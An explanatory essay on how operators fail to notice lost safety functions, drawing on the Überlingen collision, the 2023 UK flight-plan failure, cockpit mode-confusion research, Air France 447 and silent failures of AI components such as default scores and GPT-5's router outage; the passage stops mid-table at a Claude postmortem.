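| 21:33:36 to 21:34:45 | Karlsruhe tries to phone Zurich eleven times |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | Collision-avoidance equipment on board instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:00 | The audible alert goes off in Zurich, but nobody reports hearing it |
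| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

BFU calculated that the controller had until 21:33:49 to tell the Tupolev to descend if the aircraft were to keep the required separation with a normal descent. The visual alert would have given him almost 50 seconds to do so. Karlsruhe first tried to call him only 13 seconds before the deadline. If the call had got through, the aircraft might still have come closer than the rule allowed, but the controller could have acted about a minute earlier than he did.

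Karlsruhe's controllers could also have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency. They didn't, because the rules required them to coordinate with Zurich first. The BFU agreed with their decision, because a broadcast would probably have caused confusion, and nobody knows whether either crew was listening to that frequency.

### What the controller knew

The controller knew that his radar was in fallback mode and remembered the 7-mile rule, but he misunderstood what the mode did, which is also a form of mode confusion. Most of the Zurich controllers BFU interviewed were not fully familiar with what they lost in fallback mode either.

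Zurich's management had issued two written instructions about the new airspace sectors, but neither listed how the work would affect the controllers' equipment. A memorandum dated 25 June named the affected systems and stated that controllers would have to work in fallback mode. It did not explain that this meant losing the visual alert and automatic labels, and it omitted the telephone shutdown. The oral briefing before the work began did not mention that technicians would disconnect the main radar computer.

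Neither controller on duty had read the written notices, although their schedule allowed ten minutes a day for reading them. The BFU considered this relatively unimportant because the notices would not have told the controllers what they needed to know. The screen did not show that the alert was unavailable either.

BFU is inconsistent about what the controller knew. In its analysis, it describes him as remembering "only later on" that the visual alert was off, but in its findings, it states that he was not aware of this. He may have forgotten it or never learned it, but either way he didn't know it when he needed to.

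The missing alert was only one of several changes that night:

| Change | Did the controller know? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic labels for new aircraft | Yes | He had to label them by hand |
| No visual conflict alert | Apparently not | He got no warning at about 21:33 |
| Direct telephone lines off | Yes | Karlsruhe couldn't reach him |
| Backup telephone faulty | Only when he tried to use it | Repeated attempts to call took up his attention |
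| Direct lines back on at 21:34:37 | Probably not | Four incoming calls went unanswered |
| Extra technical staff in the room | He didn't know what they were there for | He didn't ask them for help |

The telephone outage suggests that an operator's awareness of a loss is not enough. The controller knew that the direct lines were off. He had refused the technicians' first request to switch them off because he needed them, but agreed a few minutes later when a system manager assured him that the backup was available. Nobody had told the neighbouring centres about the outage, and incoming calls did not switch to the backup automatically. BFU thinks the controller probably ignored the ringing when the lines came back because nobody had told him they were working again. The operator therefore needs to know when a function returns as well as when it is lost.

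### Staffing and the second workstation

The BFU did not list the missing alert among the causes of the accident. It concluded that the fallback radar was good enough for safe operation, since controllers must be able to keep aircraft apart without a conflict alert. On the Zurich side, it blamed the controller's late instruction and management's failure to keep every open workstation staffed.

One controller was doing the work of several people. For years, management had tolerated an unofficial practice in which one of the two night controllers handled all the traffic while the other rested in a lounge, too far from the control room for the two to call out to each other. The remaining controller was also acting as supervisor, so he was the one who should have noticed that he was overloaded.

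A delayed Airbus then needed guidance into Friedrichshafen, a nearby airport. The controller handled it from a second workstation, which used a different radio frequency and displayed the map at another scale. He tried several times to phone the airport, but the backup telephone was faulty. The BFU found that during the last five minutes he paid more attention to the Airbus than to the other two aircraft.

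The staffing explanation is strong, because a second controller would probably have noticed two aircraft converging at the same height. But it is connected to what the controllers knew. The second controller left about two minutes after the switch to fallback mode, when neither of them knew that the Airbus was coming. Chris Johnson, a computer scientist who reviewed the BFU's findings for EUROCONTROL, suggests in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) that the second controller might have stayed if they had known that the telephone lines were down.

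Johnson puts more weight on the lack of a risk assessment before the work. He argues that low staffing alone was not the root cause, and that having too many people on a quiet shift can lead to boredom and complacency. The danger came from combining low staffing with the loss of several technical supports. The air traffic company had set up a department to assess such risks, but BFU found that the department did not know about the planned work. Johnson admits that nobody can test whether an assessment would have prevented the collision.

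### Conflicting instructions in the cockpit

Both aircraft carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The two systems coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The Boeing's captain followed the TCAS instruction to descend. The Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend on the controller's orders when TCAS instructed them to climb. The co-pilot questioned the descent twice, but the crew kept following the controller.

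EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The collision happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

The controller could not see the TCAS instructions, because the equipment did not transmit them to the ground. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the Airbus's crew was calling on the other frequency and he did not hear the report. The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule for choosing between conflicting instructions, because their manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS but also described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions.

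This part of the accident would have been just as dangerous with the radar in normal mode. But the BFU believes that if the visual alert had been working, the controller would have separated the aircraft before TCAS became involved.

### Would knowing have been enough?

A working alert would very probably have prevented the collision. It is less certain that the controller would have prevented it if he had merely known the alert was off. BFU notes that controllers should not separate traffic differently when the alert is missing, although they may plan more cautiously. The controller might have checked the upper airspace more often or asked his colleague to stay, but he could also have become just as absorbed in the Airbus.

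The accident supports the fairly modest claim that the controllers had no chance to make up for the loss because they did not know about it. Almost every other safeguard was also weaker than usual at the time. The BFU later recommended that Swiss control centres indicate at the affected workstation when the alert is unavailable.

### The UK flight-planning failure of 2023

On 28 August 2023, air traffic staff in Britain lost a system that mattered to almost every flight, and they knew at once. NATS, the company that controls most UK air traffic, uses software to pick out the UK part of each flight plan and send it to controllers. That morning, the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the UK aviation regulator appointed, explains what happened next:

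1. The software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and began looking for the point where it would leave.
2. It rejected the first two candidates, because EUROCONTROL had added them during processing and they were not in the airline's original plan.
3. The third candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
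4. The software accepted the match, which meant that the flight would leave UK airspace long before entering it. Recognising that this was impossible, the software raised a critical error and disconnected itself.

The backup took over and received the same plan. It had its own power supply and was in another room, but it ran the same software, so it failed in the same way and also shut down. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. NATS had specified how the software should handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer left out the necessary logic. In almost five years, the software had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering this combination.

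NATS and the manufacturer told the panel that the backup was mainly intended for hardware failures. The manufacturer agreed that, with hindsight, the design should not have passed the backup a flight plan that had just stopped the primary.

The software could have skipped the plan, but NATS argued that there was no way to determine whether one plan was faulty or many. Skipping a plan silently could also have left controllers with no data on an approaching aircraft. Shutting down avoided the risk of losing one flight's data unnoticed, but it caused an obvious loss of automatic processing for all flights.

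### How known losses became delay

The failure happened at 8:32 am, and alerts reached the flight-plan staff and engineers immediately. According to NATS, controllers still had four hours of stored flight data, but it was becoming less accurate as flights changed their routes and times. Staff could type in about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with around 800 processed automatically in a busy hour. They used most of that capacity to update flights already in the air.

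Supervisors met at 10:00 and agreed to restrict traffic. From 11:00, they allowed 360 flights an hour through UK airspace, then cut this to 60 at 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00. Engineers restored automatic processing at about 14:30, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

The review panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure. About three-quarters of the day's planned flights operated, but the disruption lasted for days. Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* gives estimates that cancellations affected 300,000 passengers, delays of more than three hours affected 95,000, and shorter delays affected another 300,000. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

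Staff knew what they had lost, but for more than four hours they didn't know why. The faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue, and each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan again and shut down. The engineer qualified to restart the hardware was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS didn't contact the manufacturer until 12:39 pm, and the manufacturer then found a solution within about half an hour.

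To keep flights safe, controllers needed to know that new data had stopped arriving, how long the old data would remain usable and how many flights they could handle without it. They didn't need to know the cause, although finding it sooner would have shortened the delay.

A larger manual backup might also have reduced it. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff could provide 80% of the automatic capacity during the busiest seven months, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. It warned that so much typing would introduce more errors. The panel agreed that this was not worth doing but asked NATS to look for cheaper ways to keep traffic moving.

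### The American failures of 2026

The FAA's two outages in autumn 2026 were also obvious and led to restrictions. The first led to a pause in flights in the Northeast on 21 September, and the second led to a nationwide ground stop on 13 November.

An obvious failure can reveal an earlier loss that nobody had noticed. In the September outage at the FAA's Philadelphia facility, the loss of the main circuit was obvious. But staff may not notice a fault in a backup, such as the line that the construction crew had cut, until they need the backup. Similarly, the controller at Zurich discovered that his backup telephone was faulty only when he tried to make a call.

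### Do unknown losses cost safety?

The contrast between Zurich and the later failures suggests that losses cause delay when operators know about them and reduce safety when they don't. The UK case supports the link between known losses and delay, but knowing about a loss keeps people safe only if somebody can act on it. Supervisors in the UK had the authority and time to restrict traffic. In Zurich, the controller knew about the loss of the telephones but had no separate supervisor to reduce his workload, and that loss also contributed to the accident.

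The cases also differ in ways unrelated to awareness. The UK software handled plans hours before controllers needed them, and stored data gave staff time to respond. The alert lost at Zurich mattered in the last few minutes before a collision. UK staffing was at its planned level, while Zurich had one controller at work. Any of these differences could explain much of the contrast.

The evidence also has a selection problem. Investigators examined the fallback mode in Zurich because two aircraft had collided. If the same alert had been missing on a night without converging aircraft, there would have been no accident report. If, say, 1,000 unnoticed losses led to one collision, the public record might contain only the loss that preceded the collision, which would make unnoticed losses look far more dangerous than they are.

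Even if none of the three obvious failures harmed anyone, three cases are too few to rule out a very high risk. If each such failure had a 63% chance of causing an accident, the chance of all three ending safely would still be (1 − 0.63)³, or about 5%.

A better reason to worry about unnoticed losses is that some functions give no sign when they stop. Suppose flight plans arrive at random at an average of 800 an hour. If the system is working, the chance of a whole minute without one is about one in 600,000, so staff would soon suspect a fault even without an alarm. But if a conflict alert normally appears once every ten hours, the chance of seeing none for 20 minutes is about 97% even when the system is working perfectly. The Zurich controller had been in fallback mode for about 20 minutes when his alert was due, so he could have learned almost nothing from its absence until then.

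This reasoning applies to any kind of software, including AI. Controllers would probably notice if a learned planning tool stopped sending its usual recommendations, but they could easily miss the loss of a learned tool that only warns of rare conflicts. Checking that the model is running would not always reveal the loss. Zurich's main computer ran normally throughout, and the fault was in its connection to the screen. A check would have found the loss only if it had tested whether an alert could reach the controller.

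## Why operators misjudge the mode: experiments and formal analysis

Most of the Zurich controllers knew how to work in fallback mode but did not know all the functions they would lose in it. Psychologists have studied mistakes like this since the early 1980s, first in people using text editors and later in airline pilots.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman described mode errors in a 1981 paper on slips, which are actions that differ from what the person intended. In some early text editors, the same key typed a letter in one mode and deleted text in another, so a writer who lost track of the mode could delete a paragraph by typing. But these editors changed mode only on the writer's command, so a writer who remembered every keystroke would always have known the mode.

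Pilots of automated airliners no longer have that safeguard. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that an autopilot can change mode because the pilot pressed something, because the aircraft reached a programmed altitude, or because the computer intervened to prevent an unsafe speed. Pilots therefore can't work out the mode from their own actions alone. They have to predict what the automation will do and check that it has done it. A pilot who misjudges the mode can also get into trouble by doing nothing, whereas a writer's mode error does damage only when the writer presses a key.

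Sarter and Woods cite the crash of an Airbus A320 short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990, which killed 92 people. By their account, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. The autopilot had already begun to level off, so the change put it into open descent, a mode in which the engines idle. The crew discovered this about ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

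### Twenty pilots in a Boeing 737 trainer

To study such problems under controlled conditions, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing training for them. Each flew with an instructor, who played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and recorded the responses.

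Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. They did much worse in unusual situations.

| Situation | What the pilot needed to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | The autothrottle will push the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it | 16 of 20 left out this step |
| Accelerating for takeoff | Which two autothrottle labels will appear | 5 of 20 named both |
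| Descending to land | The altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 of 20 remembered it |
| Leaving an automatic approach to avoid another aircraft | Three ways to switch the approach mode off | 3 of 20 knew all three, and 7 knew none |

Three of the 16 pilots who forgot the autothrottle realised their mistake when the instructor asked about it. They knew the fact but hadn't used it. Psychologists call this kind of knowledge inert. One of the four who got it right was only following what he took to be standard procedure and didn't know why the step mattered.

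The observer also switched off the glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway. The aircraft kept descending at the same rate, and the only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared, so the pilots, like the Zurich controller, had to notice that something was missing. Some took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. Only 54% then knew what the loss meant, and 15% knew how the effect would differ below 1,500 feet, where both autopilots disconnect. These percentages fit a group of 13 pilots, so some of the 20 may not have answered.

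Many of the results are answers to questions, not mistakes made in flight. Sarter and Woods also chose situations that had caused trouble in earlier surveys, so the figures don't show how often pilots misjudge the mode in ordinary flying. Experience helped with frequent tasks. At least once, five of the six trainees entered a new target but forgot to activate the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experience helps less with an abandoned takeoff, which a pilot may go years without doing outside a simulator.

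Sarter and Woods still found mode errors with more advanced automation when they ran a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320 (*Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, 2000). Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to intervene late or not at all, possibly because the A320's systems did more on their own.

### Looking without understanding

A pilot can miss a mode change by not looking at the display or by not understanding it. In a 2007 study, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used eye tracking to tell these causes apart. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) appears to describe the same experiment while it was still in progress. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Three times, the researchers put a false mode label on the display, twice for pitch and once for the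 autothrottle.

They also set up a real problem, which is the main example in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023). During the cruise, the aircraft was in a mode called VNAV ALT, which would hold its altitude when it was supposed to start descending. Four of the 20 pilots switched to the correct mode in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the mode label but did nothing about it. Many of the pilots were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

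A brighter label might have helped the seven who apparently never looked, but probably not the nine who did. Mumaw blamed training that covered how to operate the automation but not why or when to use each mode. Airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job, where the automation gave them too little feedback to work out its logic.

Very few of the pilots who looked at the false labels or the wrong settings corrected them. The false labels are weaker evidence of confusion than the wrong settings, because if the aircraft was still flying normally, a pilot who trusted the airspeed and altitude over the label had reached the right conclusion. The study found that pilots watched these basic readings much more than the mode labels. Relying on them usually works, but it can't reveal a mode like VNAV ALT, because speed and altitude look normal until the aircraft should descend.

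Telling pilots to concentrate harder is unlikely to help. NASA reported in a 2020 review that monitoring can get worse after as little as 15 minutes, sooner than Bainbridge thought.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost reliable airspeed readings at 35,000 feet, probably because ice crystals had blocked its speed probes. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, and all 228 people on board died. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, published its final report in 2012.

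The bad data set off two fallbacks at almost the same time. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots as its fallback to fly by hand, and the flight controls they had to use degraded from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall (lose much of their lift). Alternate law removed this protection and made the aircraft more sensitive in roll.

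The cockpit made the first change much more obvious than the others.

| Change | What the crew could see or hear |
|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected | A distinctive alarm, a red warning light and a message |
| Stall protection lost | A message that the controls were in alternate law, with the words "PROT LOST", and amber crosses in place of green marks on the attitude display |
| Stall warning cut out at very low measured speed | Silence |

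The pilot who was not flying read out "alternate law" and "protections" within about 20 seconds, so at least one pilot had seen the message. The message did not specify which protections had been lost. Nobody knows whether either pilot realised that pulling back on the stick could now stall the aircraft.

The flying pilot raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet and slowed. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers treated the sensor data behind the warning as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. The airspeed readings had recovered within about a minute of the first failure, but the flight controls stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight.

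Mode confusion would explain some of this. In normal law, the pilot could have held the stick fully back without stalling, and he may have expected the same here. But the BEA also considered that he might have thought the aircraft was going too fast. It noted that guidance bars on the display had disappeared and come back several times, and may have encouraged him to keep the nose up. The crew never mentioned the stall warning, so they may have been too overloaded to reason about control laws. There is firmer evidence that the crew got a loud alarm for the change that required them to take over, but a line of text for the change that made a common reaction dangerous.

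### Comparing the machine with the operator's picture of it

Engineers can look for mode confusion before anyone uses a system. They describe the machine as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and describe the operator's understanding in the same way. Using a form of model checking, a program then tries every possible order of events and lists each pair (*m*, *b*) that can occur, where *m* is the machine's state and *b* is the state the operator believes it is in. A pair is a problem if the operator should act differently in *m* than in *b*.

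Suppose a self-driving warehouse truck has one green lamp that is lit whenever the truck drives itself. With the AI on, a learned model recognises people and stops the truck for them. If the camera fails, the truck falls back to following a painted line and stops only when its bumper touches something. The workers have learned that a green lamp means the truck will stop for them.

| Event | State of the truck (*m*) | Lamp | Worker's belief (*b*) |
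|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Off | Off | Off |
| Someone presses start | AI on | Green | AI on |
| The camera fails | Fallback | Green | AI on |

Three truck states and two beliefs make six pairs, but only these three can occur. In the third, a worker may step in front of a truck that won't stop.

One repair is to make the lamp amber in fallback. The bad pair can still occur while the worker is looking elsewhere, but it disappears if the worker checks the lamp before stepping out. Another repair is to fit a laser scanner that stops the truck for people in both states. The single green lamp would then be enough, because the worker would not need to know which controller was driving.

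### The autopilot that didn't level off

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, tried this on a real incident. In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew simulated missions in DC-9 and MD-88 airliners. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet, and the following happened:

1. The captain set 5,000 feet as the target. This armed altitude capture, the function that makes the aircraft level off.
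2. Near the target, the autopilot switched itself to a levelling-off mode. In doing so it disarmed altitude capture, which had done its job.
3. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, and altitude capture was no longer armed to start it again.
4. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute. The captain intervened, and it levelled off at about 5,500.

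After seeing the result, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He was still wrong about the mode, because it had armed and then disarmed itself, and the main clue had been a label that went blank.

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its vertical mode and whether altitude capture was armed, and the pilot's understanding with only one, whether the aircraft was going to level off at the target. The program found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds.

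Rushby then tested a repair that two other researchers had proposed after checking the design by hand. The program showed that, with this repair, pressing the altitude-hold button would cancel the capture without the pilot expecting it. Correcting that exposed another problem. If the pilot pressed the capture button again close to the target, they would think they had cancelled the levelling-off, but the aircraft would level off anyway. After one more change, the program checked all seven remaining states and found no disagreement between the pilot's expectations and the aircraft's behaviour.

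It can also test what happens when a pilot forgets. Rushby added a rule that let the pilot's belief become wrong at any time, and a light that showed whether capture was armed. If the pilot checked the light before every action, no action had a surprising result.

Finding the original surprise is limited evidence for the method, because Rushby already knew about it. The two problems found in the repaired design are better evidence, since the manual check had not reported them. But Rushby did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot, and the model left out nearly all the physics, such as speed and rate of climb. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) therefore combined the exhaustive search with simulation, which can represent how an aircraft moves over time.

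### When training cannot help

Asaf Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann developed a related method, which they set out in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). They start from the operator's task and group together the machine states that the operator doesn't need to tell apart. They then run the machine alongside the user's model of it, with the display as the link between them, and look for three kinds of fault:

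- The user thinks the machine is in one group of states when it is in another.
- The machine can make a change that the user's model doesn't include.
- The user's model includes a change that the machine won't make.

The method can show whether the remedy is training or a new display. If some correct user model would work with the existing display, teaching users that model may be enough. But if two states look identical, follow the same visible events and need different actions, training can't help the user tell them apart. The warehouse truck has this fault, because a worker can't see the camera fail. Rushby notes that Degani and Heymann found a situation in an autopilot then in use where pilots could not accurately predict the result of their actions. The cruise control that Andre and Degani analysed was a milder case, because a driver who remembered setting the speed could have predicted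 the surge.

Car makers could use the same approach. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, distinguish ambiguity in the specification, which lets two cars built from it behave differently, from ambiguity in what the car shows its driver. They found 23 transitions in which the specification did not settle what would happen next, and 52 that broke at least one of their rules for a clear interface. Some of these transitions may be very rare or harmless, so the counts don't measure how likely accidents are, but they do give designers a list of transitions to review before the car is on the road.

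### Does behavior show what a driver believes?

These methods start from an assumed belief. Measuring what drivers actually believe is harder, and researchers don't agree on what to measure. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) reviews how driving studies do it. Typical measures include how drivers react when the automation makes an error, where they look, whether they do other tasks, and how they answer questionnaires. Some researchers separate general knowledge of how each mode works from knowledge of which mode is on now. One group counts drivers as confused only if they understand how the modes work but are wrong about which one is on. By that definition, a driver who knows that lane centring is on but thinks it can handle roadworks isn't confused, although they may be in just as much danger.

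Plum and Shi's main argument is that behavior is an unreliable sign of awareness. They imagine a driver who answers a text message while using a system that requires constant attention. The driver may think the car is in a mode that allows texting, which is mode confusion, or may know that it isn't and text anyway, which is deliberate misuse. An observer would see the same behavior in both cases. A confused driver may also do the right thing by luck, or because the car prompts them to.

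Suppose 20 of 100 drivers are confused about the mode, and half of them text. Of the other 80, 10% also text. A researcher who treats texting as a sign of confusion will count 18 confused drivers, close to the true 20. But eight of those 18 know which mode they are in, so a clearer display would not help them, and the researcher has missed ten drivers who are confused.

Survey results can also be hard to interpret. In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, 53% of drivers who regularly used General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. The figure was 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, though none of these cars was self-driving. Some drivers may have misunderstood their system, while others may have understood it and accepted the risk. The differences between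 makes could come from the design of the systems or from who buys the cars.

Mumaw and Billman are more optimistic about behavior as a measure of awareness. They suggest that the right control action may be the "gold standard", because a pilot who takes it has probably noticed and understood the problem. The two positions are compatible if the action is specific enough. A pilot is unlikely to change VNAV ALT to the correct mode by accident, so that change is good evidence of awareness. Keeping both hands on the wheel is weak evidence, since many drivers do that in every mode. Failing to act is harder to interpret in both settings, so both papers recommend combining several measures.

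The Tesla crashes are ambiguous in the same way. A driver who left the road soon after overriding Autosteer may have been confused about the mode, or may have been distracted and jerked the wheel without any belief about which mode was active.

### Is "mode confusion" only a label?

Critics can object that "mode confusion" describes an accident without explaining it. An investigator sees that a pilot did not react to a mode change, concludes that the pilot was confused about the mode, and then cites the confusion as the reason. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticized "complacency" and "situation awareness" in a similar way in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). The objection could also be raised about the Bangalore case, where Sarter and Woods infer from what happened next that the pilot "must not have been aware" of being so close to the target altitude.

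Sarter and Woods partly agree with the critics. They call situation awareness "just a label" for several mental processes and think researchers should study those processes, such as how people shift their attention, instead of arguing over a definition.

Formal models offer a better answer because their predictions can be tested. Rushby's model predicts that a pilot who expects the aircraft to level off will be surprised if they change the climb rate just after the autopilot begins to level off, but not if they change it a minute earlier. Researchers could test this in a simulator by varying when they ask for a new climb rate. If pilots were surprised equally often at both moments, the explanation would be wrong. Researchers could then add the light and see whether the surprises become rarer.

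This reply works for designs but not for past accidents. A model can show that a cockpit would mislead anyone with a certain belief, but it can't show that a particular pilot held that belief. For Air France 447, it could establish only that a crew who still relied on normal law would be in danger. Investigators would do better to report which states looked alike and what the crew did, and treat confusion as one possible explanation.

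### When behavior shifts but the mode does not

Learned components make formal analysis harder because their behavior can change while the named mode stays the same. Suppose the warehouse gives its staff dark overalls, and the truck's model often fails to recognise people wearing them. The camera is working and the lamp is green, so the worker correctly believes that the AI is on, but is wrong about what the truck will do. A program that only compares the mode the worker believes is active with the actual mode will find no mismatch.

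Strictly speaking, the truck is in a different mode, since a mode is whatever determines how the system responds. But the designers never listed this mode, and the truck cannot detect it. Engineers can add it to the formal model as a hidden state, "AI on but missing people", which the truck may enter at any time. The program will then report that the worker can be wrong about the mode whenever the truck is running. Changing the lamp can't fix this unless something else, such as the laser scanner, detects the people the AI misses. The analysis is still useful because it shows the designers that this hazard needs a different kind of protection.

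Software updates can have the same effect. A retrained model may brake later than the old one at a junction the driver uses every day, even though the name and dashboard symbol are unchanged. Rushby suggests checking a pilot's understanding of one aircraft, such as the A320, against another, such as the A340, to find out what the pilot has to relearn. Engineers could compare two versions of a conventional controller the same way, because they can write down the rules of both. For a neural network, they would usually have to run both versions on many test situations and look for differences, and they could miss any change that the tests did not cover.

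## What changes when an AI component drops out without notice

When a learned model doesn't respond, the program that relies on it can show an error, so the operator knows the model is unavailable. The program can also substitute other output so that the rest of the system keeps running. If that output looks normal, the operator can't tell that the model isn't responding.

### How software conceals the loss

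Suppose a hospital's software gives each heart recording a risk score from 0 to 100 and alerts a clinician when the score is above 70. If the model fails, the software can still produce a score.

| What the software does | What the clinician sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Waits half a second for the model, then enters a default of 0 | A low score | Any analysis of the recording |
| Reuses the patient's previous score | A plausible score | Any change since the last recording |
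| Applies fixed rules about heart rate | A plausible score | Dangerous rhythms at a normal rate |
| Sends the recording to a smaller model | A plausible score | Whatever only the larger model can detect |

The result is always a number between 0 and 100, so later programs accept it and no error message appears.

A fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was obvious to some customers and silent for others (Cloudflare, 2025). The company uses a learned model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. On 18 November 2025, a database change more than doubled the list of features the model uses, taking it over the software's limit of 200. Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its traffic software at the time. The new version crashed, so visitors saw error pages, and an automated test caught the problem within three minutes. The old version kept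 working but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing, while those who used them to block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

No default score is neutral. At Cloudflare, a zero made people look like bots, but in the hospital it would make a sick patient look healthy. A default of 100 would follow the railway principle of treating lost evidence as danger, but it would also send the clinician an alert for every recording.

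Old data can be just as misleading. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists a recall of a GE HealthCare image viewer that might open the previous patient's exam instead of the intended one, with no warning. The company wrote to customers about it in May 2026. The viewer is conventional software, but a program that stores a model's predictions could fail in the same way.

A company that rents a model over the internet may not control whether the provider swaps it for another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a provider might switch models to save money or to reduce the load on an overloaded one. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of silent AI failures, gives an example from 2023, when developers noticed that GPT-4 was following instructions differently although OpenAI had announced no update.

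Designers can look for these routes in advance. Hong and colleagues used a checklist for their trail app to consider what would happen if a control action were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, prolonged or stopped early. For a warning, considering the first item means asking what the operator would see if the warning were missing.

### What "no alert" means

Suppose that 1% of the heart recordings show a dangerous rhythm, and that the AI catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. For 10,000 recordings, the results are:

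| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

If *h* is the share of recordings that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the risk that remains when there is no alert is

*h*(1 − *d*) / [*h*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)] = 0.001/0.9415 ≈ 0.11%.

If the AI is off, *d* and *f* are both zero, so the risk for a recording without an alert is *h*, or 1%. That is about nine times the risk when the AI is on, but the screen looks the same. A clinician who has learned to skip recordings without alerts will miss 100 dangerous ones instead of 10.

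The clinician may eventually notice the lack of alerts. A working system alerts on almost 6% of recordings, so the chance of 50 in a row without an alert is only about 5%. But most of those alerts are false alarms. Without them, the system would alert on just 0.9% of recordings, and it would take about 330 in a row without an alert to be equally unlikely. The failure of a more accurate model is therefore harder to notice, unless something other than its alerts shows whether it is working.

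### Why averages hide the loss

Engineers who monitor the system's overall performance may not see the problem either. If detection falls from 90% to 70% for 1% of operating time, the overall rate is

0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 70% = 89.8%.

The average drops by only 0.2 percentage points, although the share of dangerous recordings missed has tripled during the affected time.

Chance variation can easily hide such a small change. With *n* dangerous recordings, the standard error of a 90% detection rate is √(0.9 × 0.1/*n*). For a drop of 0.2 points to be twice the standard error, engineers would need 90,000 dangerous recordings, or nine million recordings in total. If they looked at the affected period separately, about 20 dangerous recordings would be enough to reveal a 20-point drop.

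People looking for an unannounced dropout rarely know beforehand which period to check. They can break the results down by hour, server and software version, but if they check hundreds of groups, some will look bad by chance. They also need to know which recordings really were dangerous, and in a hospital that information may arrive weeks later.

### The failed switcher at GPT-5's launch

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a router that chose between model variants for each prompt. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* lists four variants and an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems. With the router, users didn't have to choose from a long menu of models, but they depended on it to detect when a question needed more thought.

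GPT-5's router failed on the first day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the router was "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. ChatGPT still answered, so people could judge only by the quality of the answers. AI News' *Sam Altman Addresses GPT-5 Rollout Issues, Brings Back GPT-4o for Users* reports that some of them concluded that GPT-5 was worse than its predecessor. They had noticed the degradation but blamed the model, although the router caused at least part of the problem.

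Altman didn't say how many prompts the failure affected. OpenAI adjusted the router's decision rule at the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell how many complaints the failure caused. In his post, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

### Claude's misrouted requests

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives a much more detailed account of three overlapping faults in its Claude models in August and September 2025.

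| Fault | Began | Main fix | What users might see |
|---|---|---|---|
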